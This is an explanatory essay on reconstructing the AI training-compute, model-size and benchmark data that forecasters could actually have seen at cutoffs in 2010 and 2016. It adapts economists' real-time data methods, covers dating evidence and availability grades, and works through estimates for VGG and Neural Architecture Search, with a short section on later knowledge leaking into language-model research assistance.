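# Reconstructing the AI trend data available to forecasters in 2010 and 2016

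## What a data vintage is and why a test of past forecasts needs one

A data vintage is all the data on a subject as it stood on a given date, including errors and gaps. Economists need the term because statistical agencies keep correcting their figures for years after first publishing them. The growth rate available in 1980 for a quarter of 1977 differs from the rate in later tables, sometimes widely. To find out how well a forecasting method would have worked in 1980, a researcher therefore has to run it on the figures available then.

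Many forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) extend past trends in the amount of computation used to train AI systems, the price of that computation, scores on standard tests, or the computation needed to achieve a given result. One way to judge such a method is to make the forecast it would have produced at an earlier date and compare that forecast with what happened. Most of the datasets that make this easy date from 2018 or later, and researchers estimated their figures for early years in retrospect. A test therefore needs a cutoff date and must exclude any information that became available after it. A figure for an early year that was first estimated after the cutoff is called a backfilled value, and no forecaster of the time could have used it.

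### How economists rebuilt the old record

The best-developed example is a project at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, traces it to a paper whose author claimed to have a model that beat the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The author had tested the model only on the latest revised data, which the survey's forecasters did not have when they made their forecasts. A fair test would have used the data available at each survey date, but no collection of those data existed for the United States.

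Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, describe a collection they built with one snapshot of the main US economic series for every quarter from November 1965. Each snapshot contains the data an economist could have looked up on the 15th day of the quarter's middle month. They chose the middle of the quarter because the survey's participants make the forecasts under test then.

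*A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes a job that was simple in concept, typing old figures into a spreadsheet, but took eight years. Old publications often printed a revised figure without its release date, and the difference between the second and third week of February can matter for a test of forecasts. When in doubt, Croushore and Stark left a figure out until the date by which they were sure the public had it. A snapshot built this way may lack a number that a well-connected forecaster already knew, but it keeps hindsight out. They caught typing errors by checking that components added up to totals and by plotting growth rates to look for odd jumps.

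The collection went online on 10 June 1999, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set*, which logs later additions and corrections. It still has gaps, and the project's main page, *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, includes a request for historical figures to fill them.

Two vintages of the same series can differ widely. In the official figures as they stood in November 1995, inflation-adjusted US business investment grew 5.7% a year between the end of 1989 and the end of 1994, or 32% in total. In the August 1999 figures, it grew 2.7% a year over the same period, or 14% in total. Croushore and Stark attribute much of the drop to a change of method in 1996. Until then, statisticians had valued every year's purchases at the prices of one base year, most recently 1987. Computer prices were falling fast, so valuing a computer bought in 1994 at its much higher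 1987 price overstated the growth of investment. The new method, chain weighting, updates the prices from year to year. The vintage matters less for some other series. Growth in total output over the same period changed only from 2.3% a year to 1.9%, and some series, such as interest rates, never change after publication.

### A notation for vintages

X(t, v) is the value for period t as known at date v. The table gives part of Croushore's example, US real output in billions of constant dollars, at four dates.

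| Period t | v = Nov 1965 | v = Feb 1966 | v = May 1966 | v = Feb 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947, 2nd quarter | 309.0 | 309.0 | 309.0 | 1568.7 |
| 1947, 3rd quarter | 309.6 | 309.6 | 309.6 | 1568.0 |
| 1965, 3rd quarter | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3214.1 |
| 1965, 4th quarter | – | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3291.8 |
| 1966, 1st quarter | – | – | 633.8 | 3372.3 |

Each column is one vintage. Each row is the history of one figure, and the blanks at the lower left, where the quarter had not yet ended or the agency had not yet published, give such tables their triangular shape. Croushore and Stark (2002), in *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?*, define the revision between an earlier vintage i and a later vintage j as

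e(t, i, j) = X(t, j) − X(t, i).

For the third quarter of 1965, the revision between November 1965 and February 1966 was 613.0 − 609.1, or 3.9 billion dollars.

Most of the jump to the 2008 column comes from a new base year, which doesn't affect growth. Other differences between the vintages do change the growth figures. Output rose slightly between the second and third quarters of 1947 in the 1960s vintages, but fell slightly in the 2008 vintage. From the third quarter of 1965 to the first quarter of 1966, output grew 3.4% according to the May 1966 figures and 4.9% according to the 2008 figures.

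The table also shows why both figures in a growth rate have to come from the same column. An economist in February 1966 would have compared 621.7 with 613.0 and found growth of 1.4% in the last quarter of 1965. Someone who took each quarter's figure from the vintage in which it first appeared would compare 621.7 with 609.1 and get 2.1%, a rate that appears in neither vintage.

### Ordinary and comprehensive revisions, news and noise

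The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, revises its figures in a fixed sequence. It first published output for the first quarter of 2000 on 27 April of that year, then changed the figure in May, June and July. Further changes were due each July until 2003. The BEA makes these ordinary revisions as tax records and surveys arrive, because it publishes before all its sources are in.

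About every five years, BEA also carries out a comprehensive revision, in which it may change its definitions, methods and sources. By its own account, it may also recalculate annual figures as far back as 1929. (Economists often call this a "benchmark revision", which is unrelated to the benchmarks used to test AI performance.) In October 1999, BEA began to count software bought by businesses and government as investment rather than as an office expense. This raised measured average growth over the previous two decades, although nobody had discovered any unrecorded activity.

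Both sorts of revision can change the same figure many times. Croushore and Stark follow the growth rate for the first quarter of 1977. The agency first announced 5.2% at an annual rate, then raised the figure in steps to 9.6% by the end of 1980, cut it to 5.6% in the revision of late 1985, and put it at 5.0% in 2000. Comparing only the first and last values would hide the large revisions in between. An economist working in 1981 would have had a figure nearly twice as high as either.

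Economists draw another distinction, according to how the early figure relates to the later one. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, describe two extremes. A revision is "news" if the early figure was already the best forecast of the later one that the information of the day allowed, so that only new information could improve it. It removes "noise" if the early figure equalled the later one plus a measurement error, for instance from a small sample or a clerical slip. The two cases leave different statistical traces:

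- With news, the revision e(t, i, j) is uncorrelated with the early value X(t, i). The variance of the later values then equals the variance of the early values plus the variance of the revisions, so later vintages fluctuate more.
- With noise, the revision is uncorrelated with the later value X(t, j). The variance of the early values equals the variance of the later values plus the variance of the revisions, so later vintages fluctuate less.

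Mankiw and Shapiro applied these tests to US real output growth from late 1975 to 1982. The revisions between the estimate made 15 days after a quarter's end and the final figure were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Yet they found almost no information available at the time that predicted the revisions, which suggests the revisions were news. Croushore and Stark used more variables and a longer period, and their results were more mixed. Revisions in the first year after publication generally looked like news, while later revisions to consumption and business investment looked more like the removal of noise.

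The distinction between noise and news affects what a test can fairly expect of a forecaster. Noise is in principle predictable, so a careful forecaster could have allowed for some of it, whereas news by definition could not be foreseen. In AI data, correcting an arithmetical error in an estimate of a system's training computation removes noise. If a laboratory reveals years later which machines it used, and earlier estimates had made the best use of public information, the correction is news. The statistical tests are harder to apply to AI data. Mankiw and Shapiro had 29 quarters of comparable figures, each revised several times, and warned that even this was a small sample.

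### What revised data do to a test

The classic demonstration uses the US index of leading economic indicators, a composite of series such as housing permits, stock prices and new orders that tend to turn before the wider economy. Earlier evaluations had tested the index on its revised values. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, used the provisional and partly revised values available to forecasters at each date, and found a "substantial deterioration" in the forecasts.

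Researchers still disagree about how bad the index was. McGuckin and Ozyildirim worked at the Conference Board, which publishes the index and so has a stake in the answer. In *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (2003), they reproduced the negative result but blamed it on the forecasting equations. They instead used equations based on growth over several months to predict a broader measure of economic activity. Over 1968 to 2002, the index then cut the mean squared error of their forecasts by 34% on average when they used its revised values, and by 8% when they used the values as first published. Even in this more favourable account, about three quarters of the apparent benefit was unavailable to forecasters at the time. A later article, *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), also found that the index had real predictive power, for industrial production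 between 1989 and 2009. It criticised the common practice of pairing real-time values of the index with final values of production, which obscures how well the index predicts.

Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the index fitted the past because its compilers had picked components that did. McGuckin and Ozyildirim checked this by applying the list of components adopted in 1996 to the years 1989 to 1996. The newer list did somewhat worse than the old one on revised data and about equally well on real-time data, so they found no sign of hindsight in that change. The same suspicion is reasonable for any dataset compiled in hindsight, including a list of "important" AI systems drawn up by people who know which ones turned out to be important.

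Revised data do not always make a method look more accurate than it was, and replacing them with a vintage may change the result of a test very little. Croushore and Stark took a simple equation that predicts output growth from its last four values and ran it quarter by quarter from 1965, once on the vintages and once on the figures published in August 1999. Individual forecasts differed, noticeably in 1976, but the typical error (the root-mean-square error) was 2.38 percentage points with the vintages and 2.40 with the revised data. One explanation they offer is that the equation's errors were so large that the revisions made little difference.

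The researcher also has to choose which vintage supplies the outcome. Croushore argues against automatically using the latest figures, because forecasters cannot be expected to predict changes of definition. In 2008, for example, US statisticians were considering whether to count research and development as investment from 2013. The change was likely to raise measured output, but no sensible forecaster would have adjusted a forecast for it. Croushore advises scoring forecasts against early releases or against the last vintage before a comprehensive revision.

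### Why truncated later data are no substitute

A researcher who takes a shortcut by deleting every entry after the cutoff date from today's dataset runs the forecast on truncated later data, not the true vintage. For a cutoff date c and a later vintage w, the truncated data consists of the values X(t, w) for all periods t up to c, while the true vintage consists of the values X(t, c) for the same periods. The two may look alike on a chart, but the truncated data includes what was learned between c and w about the earlier periods.

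Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured the difference for the output gap, the distance between an economy's output and its long-run trend. They estimated the gap for each quarter twice, first from that quarter's vintage and then from the final data cut off at the same quarter. Since the two samples cover the same period, any difference between the results comes from data revision alone. Most of the total error usually came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series, before later data are available, and truncating the final data reproduces that difficulty. With one of their methods, though, data revision accounted for nearly all of the error in late 1995.

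So truncation is better than no precaution, and for US output it captures most of what made forecasting hard. It is less reliable for AI data. Revisions to the US output series raise or lower the value for each quarter, but revisions to a dataset of AI systems can also add or remove entries. A present-day dataset cut off at 2010 may include systems that nobody thought worth recording at the time, with values estimated from later documents, under a definition of the quantity that nobody used then. Changes to values, to the set of systems included and to definitions all count as revisions, and deleting the later rows undoes none of them.

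### The quantities that describe AI progress

Training adjusts the internal numbers of an AI system until it performs its task well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train one system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Some authors give training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

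Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware. A machine that performs 10^12 floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) and costs $1,000 delivers 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a new method reaches the same performance with less training compute.

Quantities of this kind have tended to grow by a roughly constant factor each year, so people summarise them by a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. From two values in the same vintage v, it is

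T = (t₂ − t₁) × ln 2 / ln[X(t₂, v) / X(t₁, v)].

The usual way to calculate a doubling time from more than two points is to fit a straight line to the natural logarithms of the values and divide ln 2 by its slope. In the investment example, growth of 5.7% a year gives a doubling time of 12.5 years, and growth of 2.7% a year gives 26 years.

The formula shows which revisions change a trend. Suppose training compute seems to have grown a thousandfold in six years, which gives a doubling time of about 7.2 months. If a later researcher finds that every figure was ten times too low, the ratio stays the same and so does the doubling time. If only the earliest figure was ten times too low, growth was a hundredfold and the doubling time becomes 10.8 months. A forecaster who extends the trend for another six years would then expect a further hundredfold increase instead of a thousandfold one. When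 the series is short, correcting the figure for a single early system can change the forecast this much.

### Where AI differs from economics, and why 2010 and 2016

The economists had a statistical agency to rely on. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) gave the release date, 30 September 2026, months in advance and listed the quarters open to revision, from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026. AI has no such agency or release calendar. Its figures come out in research papers, company announcements, magazine articles and web pages that their owners may later alter, and it can be harder to establish when a number became public than to find the number itself.

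Often no series existed at the cutoff date. A published series is a set of values over time that someone had compiled and released by then, and it can be looked up like an old table of output. A derivable series is one that nobody had compiled but that could have been worked out from documents then public. For example, if a paper of the time gave the size of a system and the length of its training, a reader could have calculated the training compute even though the paper did not state it. Like the output gap, a derivable series depends on a method as well as on data. The person who derives it today chooses the formula and which systems to include, and hindsight can influence both choices even when every document is of the right date. The result shows what a diligent forecaster could have known, but not whether any forecaster knew it.

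The cutoff dates 31 December 2010 and 31 December 2016 suit such a test well. Both are early enough that many forecasts made then can now be checked, and the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers of processing, began between them. It took off after such a network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. A forecaster at the end of 2010 had to extend trends from before the boom. By the end of 2016 the boom was obvious, and a program called AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go. But the laboratory OpenAI didn't publish the first compiled series of training compute until 2018, so a forecaster who wanted that trend in 2016 would have had to assemble it from the papers.

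## Deciding what was available on the cutoff date and proving it

With no statistical agency to consult, a researcher has to assemble an AI vintage document by document, in five steps:

1. Fix the cutoff date before looking at any data, so that nobody can later move it to let in a convenient figure. Here it is the end of 31 December 2010 or of 31 December 2016.
2. List the candidate series. Today's datasets are a useful index of where to look, but their compilers knew which systems turned out to matter. The search should therefore also go through surveys, magazines and conference proceedings of the time, with a note of the searches that found nothing.
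3. For each series, find a copy, or the documents behind it, with evidence that it was public by the cutoff date.
4. Grade the availability of each figure.
5. Record the figure, its dates and the evidence, in a form that keeps later corrections apart from the original.

If a document's date remains uncertain, the Philadelphia Fed project's rule applies, and the figure stays out until the date by which the public certainly had it.

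### Evidence for a date

The best evidence comes from someone other than the publisher. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves copies of web pages and puts the time of each capture in the copy's address. A capture from March 2015 proves that the text was online by then, but not when it was first posted. A missing capture doesn't prove that the page was offline, because the archive never visited many pages. Charts need extra care because the archive may have saved an image or data file on a different day from the page around it, so an old page can display a newer chart.

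Some publishers now keep dated copies themselves. The address of an archived copy of Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) includes the date and time it was archived, in September 2025. The copy also lists 12 March 2025 as the last update of the data, so citing it identifies the exact vintage.

The preprint server arXiv, where many AI papers first appear, dates every version and keeps the old ones, but its ordinary link leads to the newest version, which may postdate the cutoff. Zoph and Le posted *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a neural network that designs other neural networks, in November 2016. The link now leads to the version of February 2017. Its abstract gives an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and describes this as slightly better than the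 previous best comparable model. The abstract on Google's page for the 2017 conference version gives an error rate of 3.84% and describes it as slightly worse than the previous best. A test set with a cutoff at the end of 2016 has to use whatever error rate the November version gives.

Other documents need a second source to confirm their dates. A book's copyright page usually gives only the year, but if the author put dated drafts online, a web capture of one can show that a chart was readable months before publication. Conference slides have the date of the talk, but speakers often upload a corrected file afterwards, and the creation date inside a PDF changes when someone exports it again. A code repository keeps a history of its changes, so a researcher can restore a data file as it stood on a chosen day. But the dates in that history come from the programmer's own computer, and the owner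 may have kept the repository private for a year before opening it. To show when the public could read a figure, the researcher needs a web capture or a copy that an outsider made at the time.

### Where the evidence fails

Publishers edit pages without changing the date at the top. An archived copy of OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the first compiled series of training compute, is still dated 16 May 2018, but it includes an addendum with data for 1959 to 2012 that OpenAI added in November 2019. A reader who trusted the heading would date the addendum a year and a half too early. This error would not affect a test set in 2010 or 2016, since both 2018 and 2019 fall after the cutoff, but making it with a 2009 page that was edited in 2012 would let hindsight into a 2010 test. Finance has the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025)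 cites the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data providers no longer carry the original figures that investors had relied on.

Online spreadsheets are worse because any cell can change at any time. The research group Epoch has marked its spreadsheet *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022) as deprecated and "an old copy", but the cover sheet has no date of last edit. The year in its suggested citation, 2022, is little evidence of when a contributor last changed a given value. Epoch moved the data to an online database, whose guide describes a process for reviewing existing entries, so the figures at the same web address can differ from one month to the next. A researcher using such a source should download the file, record the date and keep a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes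 if the contents do. If nobody saved a spreadsheet at the time, the best hope is a copy attached to a paper.

Links also stop working, sometimes for a whole site at once. Papers with Code, a website that from 2018 collected benchmark results from research papers into leaderboards, closed in July 2025. The *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* from CodeSOTA, a site that offers itself as a successor, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July and lists the live leaderboards and the programming interface as lost. The underlying data largely survived. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds the evaluation tables, the links between papers and code, and the papers' abstracts. CodeSOTA also points to archived snapshots on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Coursera, an online-course company, describes the data as still public. The download links in the Papers with Code repository's instructions still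 point to the closed site's domain, so the Hugging Face copy is the safer source.

In June 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face announced a revival under the old name, with new leaderboards that AI agents generate from papers. These cannot replace the old ones. The preserved tables are also of limited use here, because the original site opened in 2018, too late for a forecaster at the end of 2016 to have consulted it, and the snapshot preserves only the final state of the leaderboards. A researcher can use the preserved tables to find papers from before the cutoff, then take each result from the version of the paper available at the cutoff.

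### Four grades of availability

Once the documents have dates, each figure gets one of four grades.

| Grade | What the evidence must show | Use in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Published series | Someone had compiled the values and released them by the cutoff date | Use as printed, mistakes included |
| Derivable series | Every input was public by the cutoff date, but nobody had compiled the series | Use in a separate run, with the method stated and a range for each assumption |
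| Known only inside an organisation | Staff had the figure or a necessary input, and the public did not | Leave out of a test of public forecasters; use only to ask what an insider could have forecast |
| Backfilled value | Someone first estimated the figure after the cutoff date | Never give it to the forecasting method; use it to score the forecast or to measure revisions |

Each number gets its own grade, even when several numbers describe the same AI system. In a test set with a 2016 cutoff, an estimate that OpenAI made in 2018 is graded "backfilled", while a new calculation from inputs that were public by the 2016 cutoff is graded "derivable", even if the two numbers agree.

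Copying the later estimate would save time but could bring in private information. In *AI and compute*, OpenAI says that it confirmed most of its estimates with the papers' authors, and that it replaced its standard assumptions where its staff had talked to an author or done the work themselves. So even when an estimate cites a public paper, the public may not have been able to reach the same number.

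A series often contains values of different grades. If nine values are derivable and a tenth is backfilled, the forecast must leave out the tenth and use only the other nine.

### The record, with one row worked in full

Each row of the record needs four kinds of dates. The date the system appeared places the value on the trend's time axis. The date the last necessary input became public determines whether forecasters could have derived the value by the cutoff, and the date someone first published the estimate determines whether it belongs to a published series. The dates of any revisions show which value a reader would have found on a given day.

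Another column gives the estimation method, for which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* (2026) has suitable labels. A figure may come from the developer, a count of operations, the hardware and training time, the cost, or the system's benchmark performance.

VGG, an image-recognition network from the University of Oxford, is a good example because its paper was unusually complete. OpenAI estimated its training compute in two ways, by counting operations and by using the hardware details. The first calculation multiplies 1.2 million images, 74 passes through them, 16 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, and a factor of six for the operations in each step and the extra work of training. The product is 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which OpenAI gives as 0.098 petaflop/s-days. The second is based on four graphics processors (GPUs), each with a top speed of 5.1 × 10^12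 FLOP/s, running for 15 days at 33% of that speed.

| Field | Entry for VGG |
|---|---|
| System appeared | September 2014, first version of the paper |
| Inputs public | April 2015 at the latest, sixth version of the paper |
| Inputs | Number of images and passes; sizes of the network's layers; four Nvidia Titan Black GPUs; training time |
| Estimate first published | 16 May 2018, by OpenAI |
| Values | 0.098 petaflop/s-days (counting operations); 0.12 (hardware) |
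| Revisions | One new row for each later dataset, with the date of the copy used |
| Grade at 31 December 2010 | None: the system did not exist |
| Grade at 31 December 2016 | OpenAI's two values: backfilled. A fresh calculation from the paper: derivable |

Recalculating even a well-documented estimate is worthwhile. The inputs of OpenAI's hardware estimate multiply out to 0.10 petaflop/s-days, not 0.12. OpenAI seems to have rounded the total up from about 8,700 to 10,000 petaflop before converting it. The difference is well within the factor of two to three that OpenAI allows for its estimates, but anyone who copied the number into a dataset would have copied the error without noticing.

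The 33% assumption is a bigger concern for a reconstruction because OpenAI based it on its own experience up to 2018. A forecaster in 2016 might have assumed anything from 20% to 50%, which gives 0.06 to 0.15 petaflop/s-days. Counting operations doesn't require this assumption, so the derivable value should come from the count, with the hardware figure as a check.

Values from later datasets belong in the same record but on separate lines, because overwriting OpenAI's figures would erase the revision the record is meant to measure. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. A value for VGG from that dataset would be dated February 2022, and a value from Epoch's database would be dated the day it was downloaded. Both would be backfilled for 2016, even if they were close to the figure a reader could have calculated from the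 VGG paper.

### An estimate that needed a later paper

Zoph and Le's Neural Architecture Search, built at Google, appeared less than two months before the 2016 cutoff. OpenAI again made two estimates of the compute used, 22 petaflop/s-days from counting operations and 31 from the hardware. The hardware estimate assumes 800 Nvidia K40 GPUs running for 28 days, and OpenAI notes that the details came from "a later paper".

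Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues first posted that paper, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, in July 2017. A footnote gives the type of GPU and the 28 days. On 31 December 2016 only the people who ran the search knew these details, so the estimate of 31 does not belong in a test of public forecasters.

It is harder to decide whether the estimate of 22 was available. Zoph and Le report training 12,800 candidate networks for 50 passes each. If the November version has the same numbers, most of the calculation was possible in time. But OpenAI's calculation also used an average of 10 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, across networks that began at 6 layers and grew by two layers with every 1,600 candidates. A reader in 2016 would have had to guess that average, so they could have derived the result only as a wide range. The record should label the average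 as a guess.

The later paper also introduced an error in a footnote, which equates 800 GPUs for 28 days with "22,400 GPU-hours". The product is 22,400 GPU-days, 24 times as much. A comparison table in *NSGA-Net* (2018), a paper on a rival search method, repeats the 22,400 hours and lists the GPUs as K80s, a model about twice as fast. Anyone who used both details and otherwise followed OpenAI's method would get 2.6 petaflop/s-days, about a twelfth of OpenAI's figure.

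The two papers give the same number of hours, but that doesn't confirm the number if one copied it from the other, so the record should note where each paper got it. A test with a cutoff at the end of 2018 would have to keep the wrong number, because it was part of the data available then.

### A record frozen on its own cutoff date

Reconstruction would be unnecessary if someone had saved the evidence at the time, as Costa (2026) did for 12 August 2026 in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. The record treats everything that happens to a figure as a separate event with its own date and version. A system's release is one event and its benchmark result is another. If the benchmark's makers later find an error or replace the test, that is added as a new event and the old result is kept. Readers can then find which results changed after a benchmark revision, which they can't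 do with an ordinary table once someone has overwritten its cells.

The record has 144 events: 62 releases, 62 benchmark results, and 20 others such as corrections, changes of method and findings that test questions had leaked into training data. Every substantive figure has an evidence grade and a link to one of 27 source records. Readers can use these links to see how many sources are independent. Of the 71 substantive quantitative events, 52 come from one programme, run by the evaluation group METR, and Costa warns against treating them as 52 separate confirmations.

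Two of Costa's practices are worth copying in a reconstruction for 2010 or 2016. Costa saved local copies of the outside datasets, including the training-compute figures from Epoch and Our World in Data (which lack values for many closed systems). Costa also published a list of four known systems that existed before the cutoff but are missing from the sample of 62, and cautions that even this list may be incomplete. Without such a list, a later user could assume that the sample includes every system that existed before the cutoff.

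Filtering the events by date does not show the data as they stood on that date, because the training-compute values all come from copies made in August 2026. For a system released in 2023, the record lists the compute figure that Epoch held three years later. The record will work very well for testing forecasts made in August 2026. For earlier dates, it gives the later data with subsequent events removed, apart from the revisions that Costa entered as separate events.

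### Language models as research assistants

A language model can search old papers much faster than a person, but its training data also covers what came later. If asked for important AI systems as of 2010, it may favour those that became famous after 2012. If asked about the hardware behind Neural Architecture Search as of 2016, it may take the K40 GPUs and the 28 days from its training data rather than from a source available at the time.

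Telling the model to disregard later knowledge does not solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models given such an instruction with models that lacked the knowledge, and found the instruction a poor substitute for actual ignorance.

Restricting a web search by date can still let in later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions each and found pervasive leakage, in part because sites update pages without changing their dates. Paleka and colleagues point out that today's search engines also rank old pages by what people now find important. Their search for Wuhan, limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "neural networks" limited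 to 2010 could similarly favour work that later proved important.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much of the reasoning behind three models' forecasts relied on information from after the cutoff. With only an instruction about the date, the share was 1.0% to 5.2%, depending on the model. Date-filtered search raised it to 4.7% to 13.1%. Checking the date of every claim and discarding any that failed reduced it to 0.8% to 1.8%.

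Filtering search results also helps, but some leaks remain. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter, a second model that looks for leaks, date limits on data tools, and a block on sites that would give away the answer. An audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found later facts in 137 of 10,000 search results that had already passed a filter. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets models search only a frozen archive of Reddit posts, and the database blocks any post written after the chosen date. This prevents leaks through search, but the model may still remember later facts from its training.

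For a reconstruction, the closest equivalent is a folder of documents whose dates a person has already checked. The assistant may search the folder and suggest what else to look for, but the record includes a figure only with the passage that supports it and the date of the document version containing that passage.

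## Training compute and model size as they could be seen in 2010 and 2016

No known series of training compute per AI system dates from before the end of 2016. At the end of 2010, forecasters had one rough history of how fast AI researchers' machines were and a few papers that gave training times. By the end of 2016, they also had a textbook's series of network sizes and a handful of compute figures for individual systems. They could also calculate the training compute of several systems with simple arithmetic from details in papers of the time.

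### What a forecaster could find in 2010

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, comes closest to providing a series. It charts the speed of the computers that ran AI programs. According to Moravec, that speed stayed near one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Hardware improved greatly, but researchers moved from a few expensive shared machines to many cheap ones, which offset the gains. After 1990 the speed doubled every year, reaching several hundred million instructions per second by 1998. Chess programs were an exception because large companies lent their best machines to run them.

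This is a history of machine speed, but training compute depends just as much on how long the machine runs. Many of the programs Moravec had in mind did no training at all. The flat line before 1990 also fits poorly with the two-year doubling of training compute that OpenAI later estimated for those decades. But the yearly doubling was a decent guide to hardware. Extended to 2010, it gives about 10^12 instructions per second. That is roughly the number of floating-point operations per second a good graphics card could reach that year, though the two units are not quite equivalent.

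Researchers were just starting to use graphics cards for AI around 2010. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported that a graphics card had cut the time needed to train a network with 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from several weeks to about a day. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues set a record for recognising handwritten digits with a large, plain network, and attributed much of their success to graphics cards. Neither paper compared its system's total computation with that of earlier systems.

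A reader could have made rough estimates from such papers. If the card in the 2009 experiment ran at a third of 10^12 FLOP/s, a day of training used about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Older systems are harder to estimate, since many papers didn't state which computer was used or how long training took. When OpenAI added systems from before 2012 to *AI and compute*, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

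Errors of that size have a limited effect on the estimated growth rate if the series is long. If training compute doubled every two years from 1986 to 2010, it doubled 12 times. A tenfold error in one end point would add or remove 3.3 doublings, changing the estimated doubling time to 1.6 or 2.8 years. A diligent forecaster in 2010 could therefore have found that growth was slow in this period, but not its exact rate.

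### The textbook's series of network sizes

The only proper series available by the end of 2016 was of network size. Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville included it in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) as a plot of the number of neurons in 20 artificial neural networks. A neuron here is a small unit that multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal.

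| No. | Network | Year | Also in the chart of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceptron | 1958 | |
| 2 | Adaptive linear element | 1960 | Yes |
| 3 | Neocognitron | 1980 | Yes |
| 4 | Early backpropagation network | 1986 | |
| 5 | Recurrent network for speech recognition | 1991 | |
| 6 | Multilayer perceptron for speech recognition | 1991 | |
| 7 | Mean field sigmoid belief network | 1996 | |
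| 8 | LeNet-5 | 1998 | |
| 9 | Echo state network | 2004 | |
| 10 | Deep belief network | 2006 | |
| 11 | Convolutional network on a graphics card | 2006 | Yes |
| 12 | Deep Boltzmann machine | 2009 | Yes |
| 13 | Deep belief network on a graphics card | 2009 | |
| 14 | Unsupervised convolutional network | 2009 | Yes |
| 15 | Multilayer perceptron on a graphics card | 2010 | Yes |
| 16 | OMP-1 network | 2011 | |
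| 17 | Distributed autoencoder | 2012 | Yes |
| 18 | Convolutional network on several graphics cards (AlexNet) | 2012 | Yes |
| 19 | Unsupervised convolutional network on a cluster of ordinary hardware | 2013 | Yes |
| 20 | GoogLeNet | 2014 | Yes |

The chart has no printed values, so anyone who wants the numbers has to read them off a logarithmic axis or go back to the original papers. The textbook gives a doubling time of roughly 2.4 years, or growth of about a third each year, counted from the introduction of hidden units (the neurons between a network's input and its output). That starting point seems to leave the first two systems out of the trend.

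The authors expected the trend to continue for decades. They wrote that unless new technology sped it up, artificial networks would not have as many neurons as the human brain until at least the 2050s. They considered even the networks of their day smaller than a frog's nervous system.

The series was public well before the book came out, appearing in the online draft by July 2015. A rougher draft from the same year, with drafting reminders still in the text, has the same 20 networks and the same doubling time but a more exact forecast of 2056. A later revision changed the date to "at least the 2050s", and the 2016 edition kept that wording. The original date is still useful for checking the chart. Counting back from 2056 to 2015 at one doubling every 2.4 years reduces the human brain's 86 billion neurons to about 600,000, which is close to the size of AlexNet.

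Forecasters in 2016 could have used this as a published series. By 2010, 15 of the 20 systems already existed, but nobody had compiled them into a series.

### Why neuron counts are a poor stand-in for training compute

The number of operations in a training run is roughly proportional to

neurons × connections per neuron × training examples × passes through the examples.

A neuron count gives only the first of these four. Two networks with the same number of neurons can differ a thousandfold in training compute if one has more connections and trains longer on more data. The same chapter of the textbook also charts the connections per neuron in 10 of the 20 networks, and the sizes of datasets since the early 1900s. A reader in 2016 could therefore find some data on three of the four ingredients within a few pages. But the dataset chart doesn't show which networks were trained on which datasets,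 and the chapter doesn't give the number of passes.

Parameter counts can also understate growth in computation. AlexNet, which won the 2012 image-recognition contest, and ResNet, Microsoft's winning network of 2015, each had about 60 million parameters. In *High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016), William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave 1.4 billion operations per image for AlexNet and 22.6 billion for ResNet, 16 times as many. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, so computation can grow while the number of weights stays the same. The textbook's trend would have implied only a 2.4-fold rise in neurons over those three years.

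Epoch later compiled the sizes of 139 systems in *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* and warned that model size is hardly comparable across domains or even designs. It cited networks that use only some of their parameters on each example and so need much less computation. It also found no break in the growth of model size in 2011–2012, when OpenAI's compute series speeds up. A forecaster who tracked only model size would have seen little sign that anything had changed.

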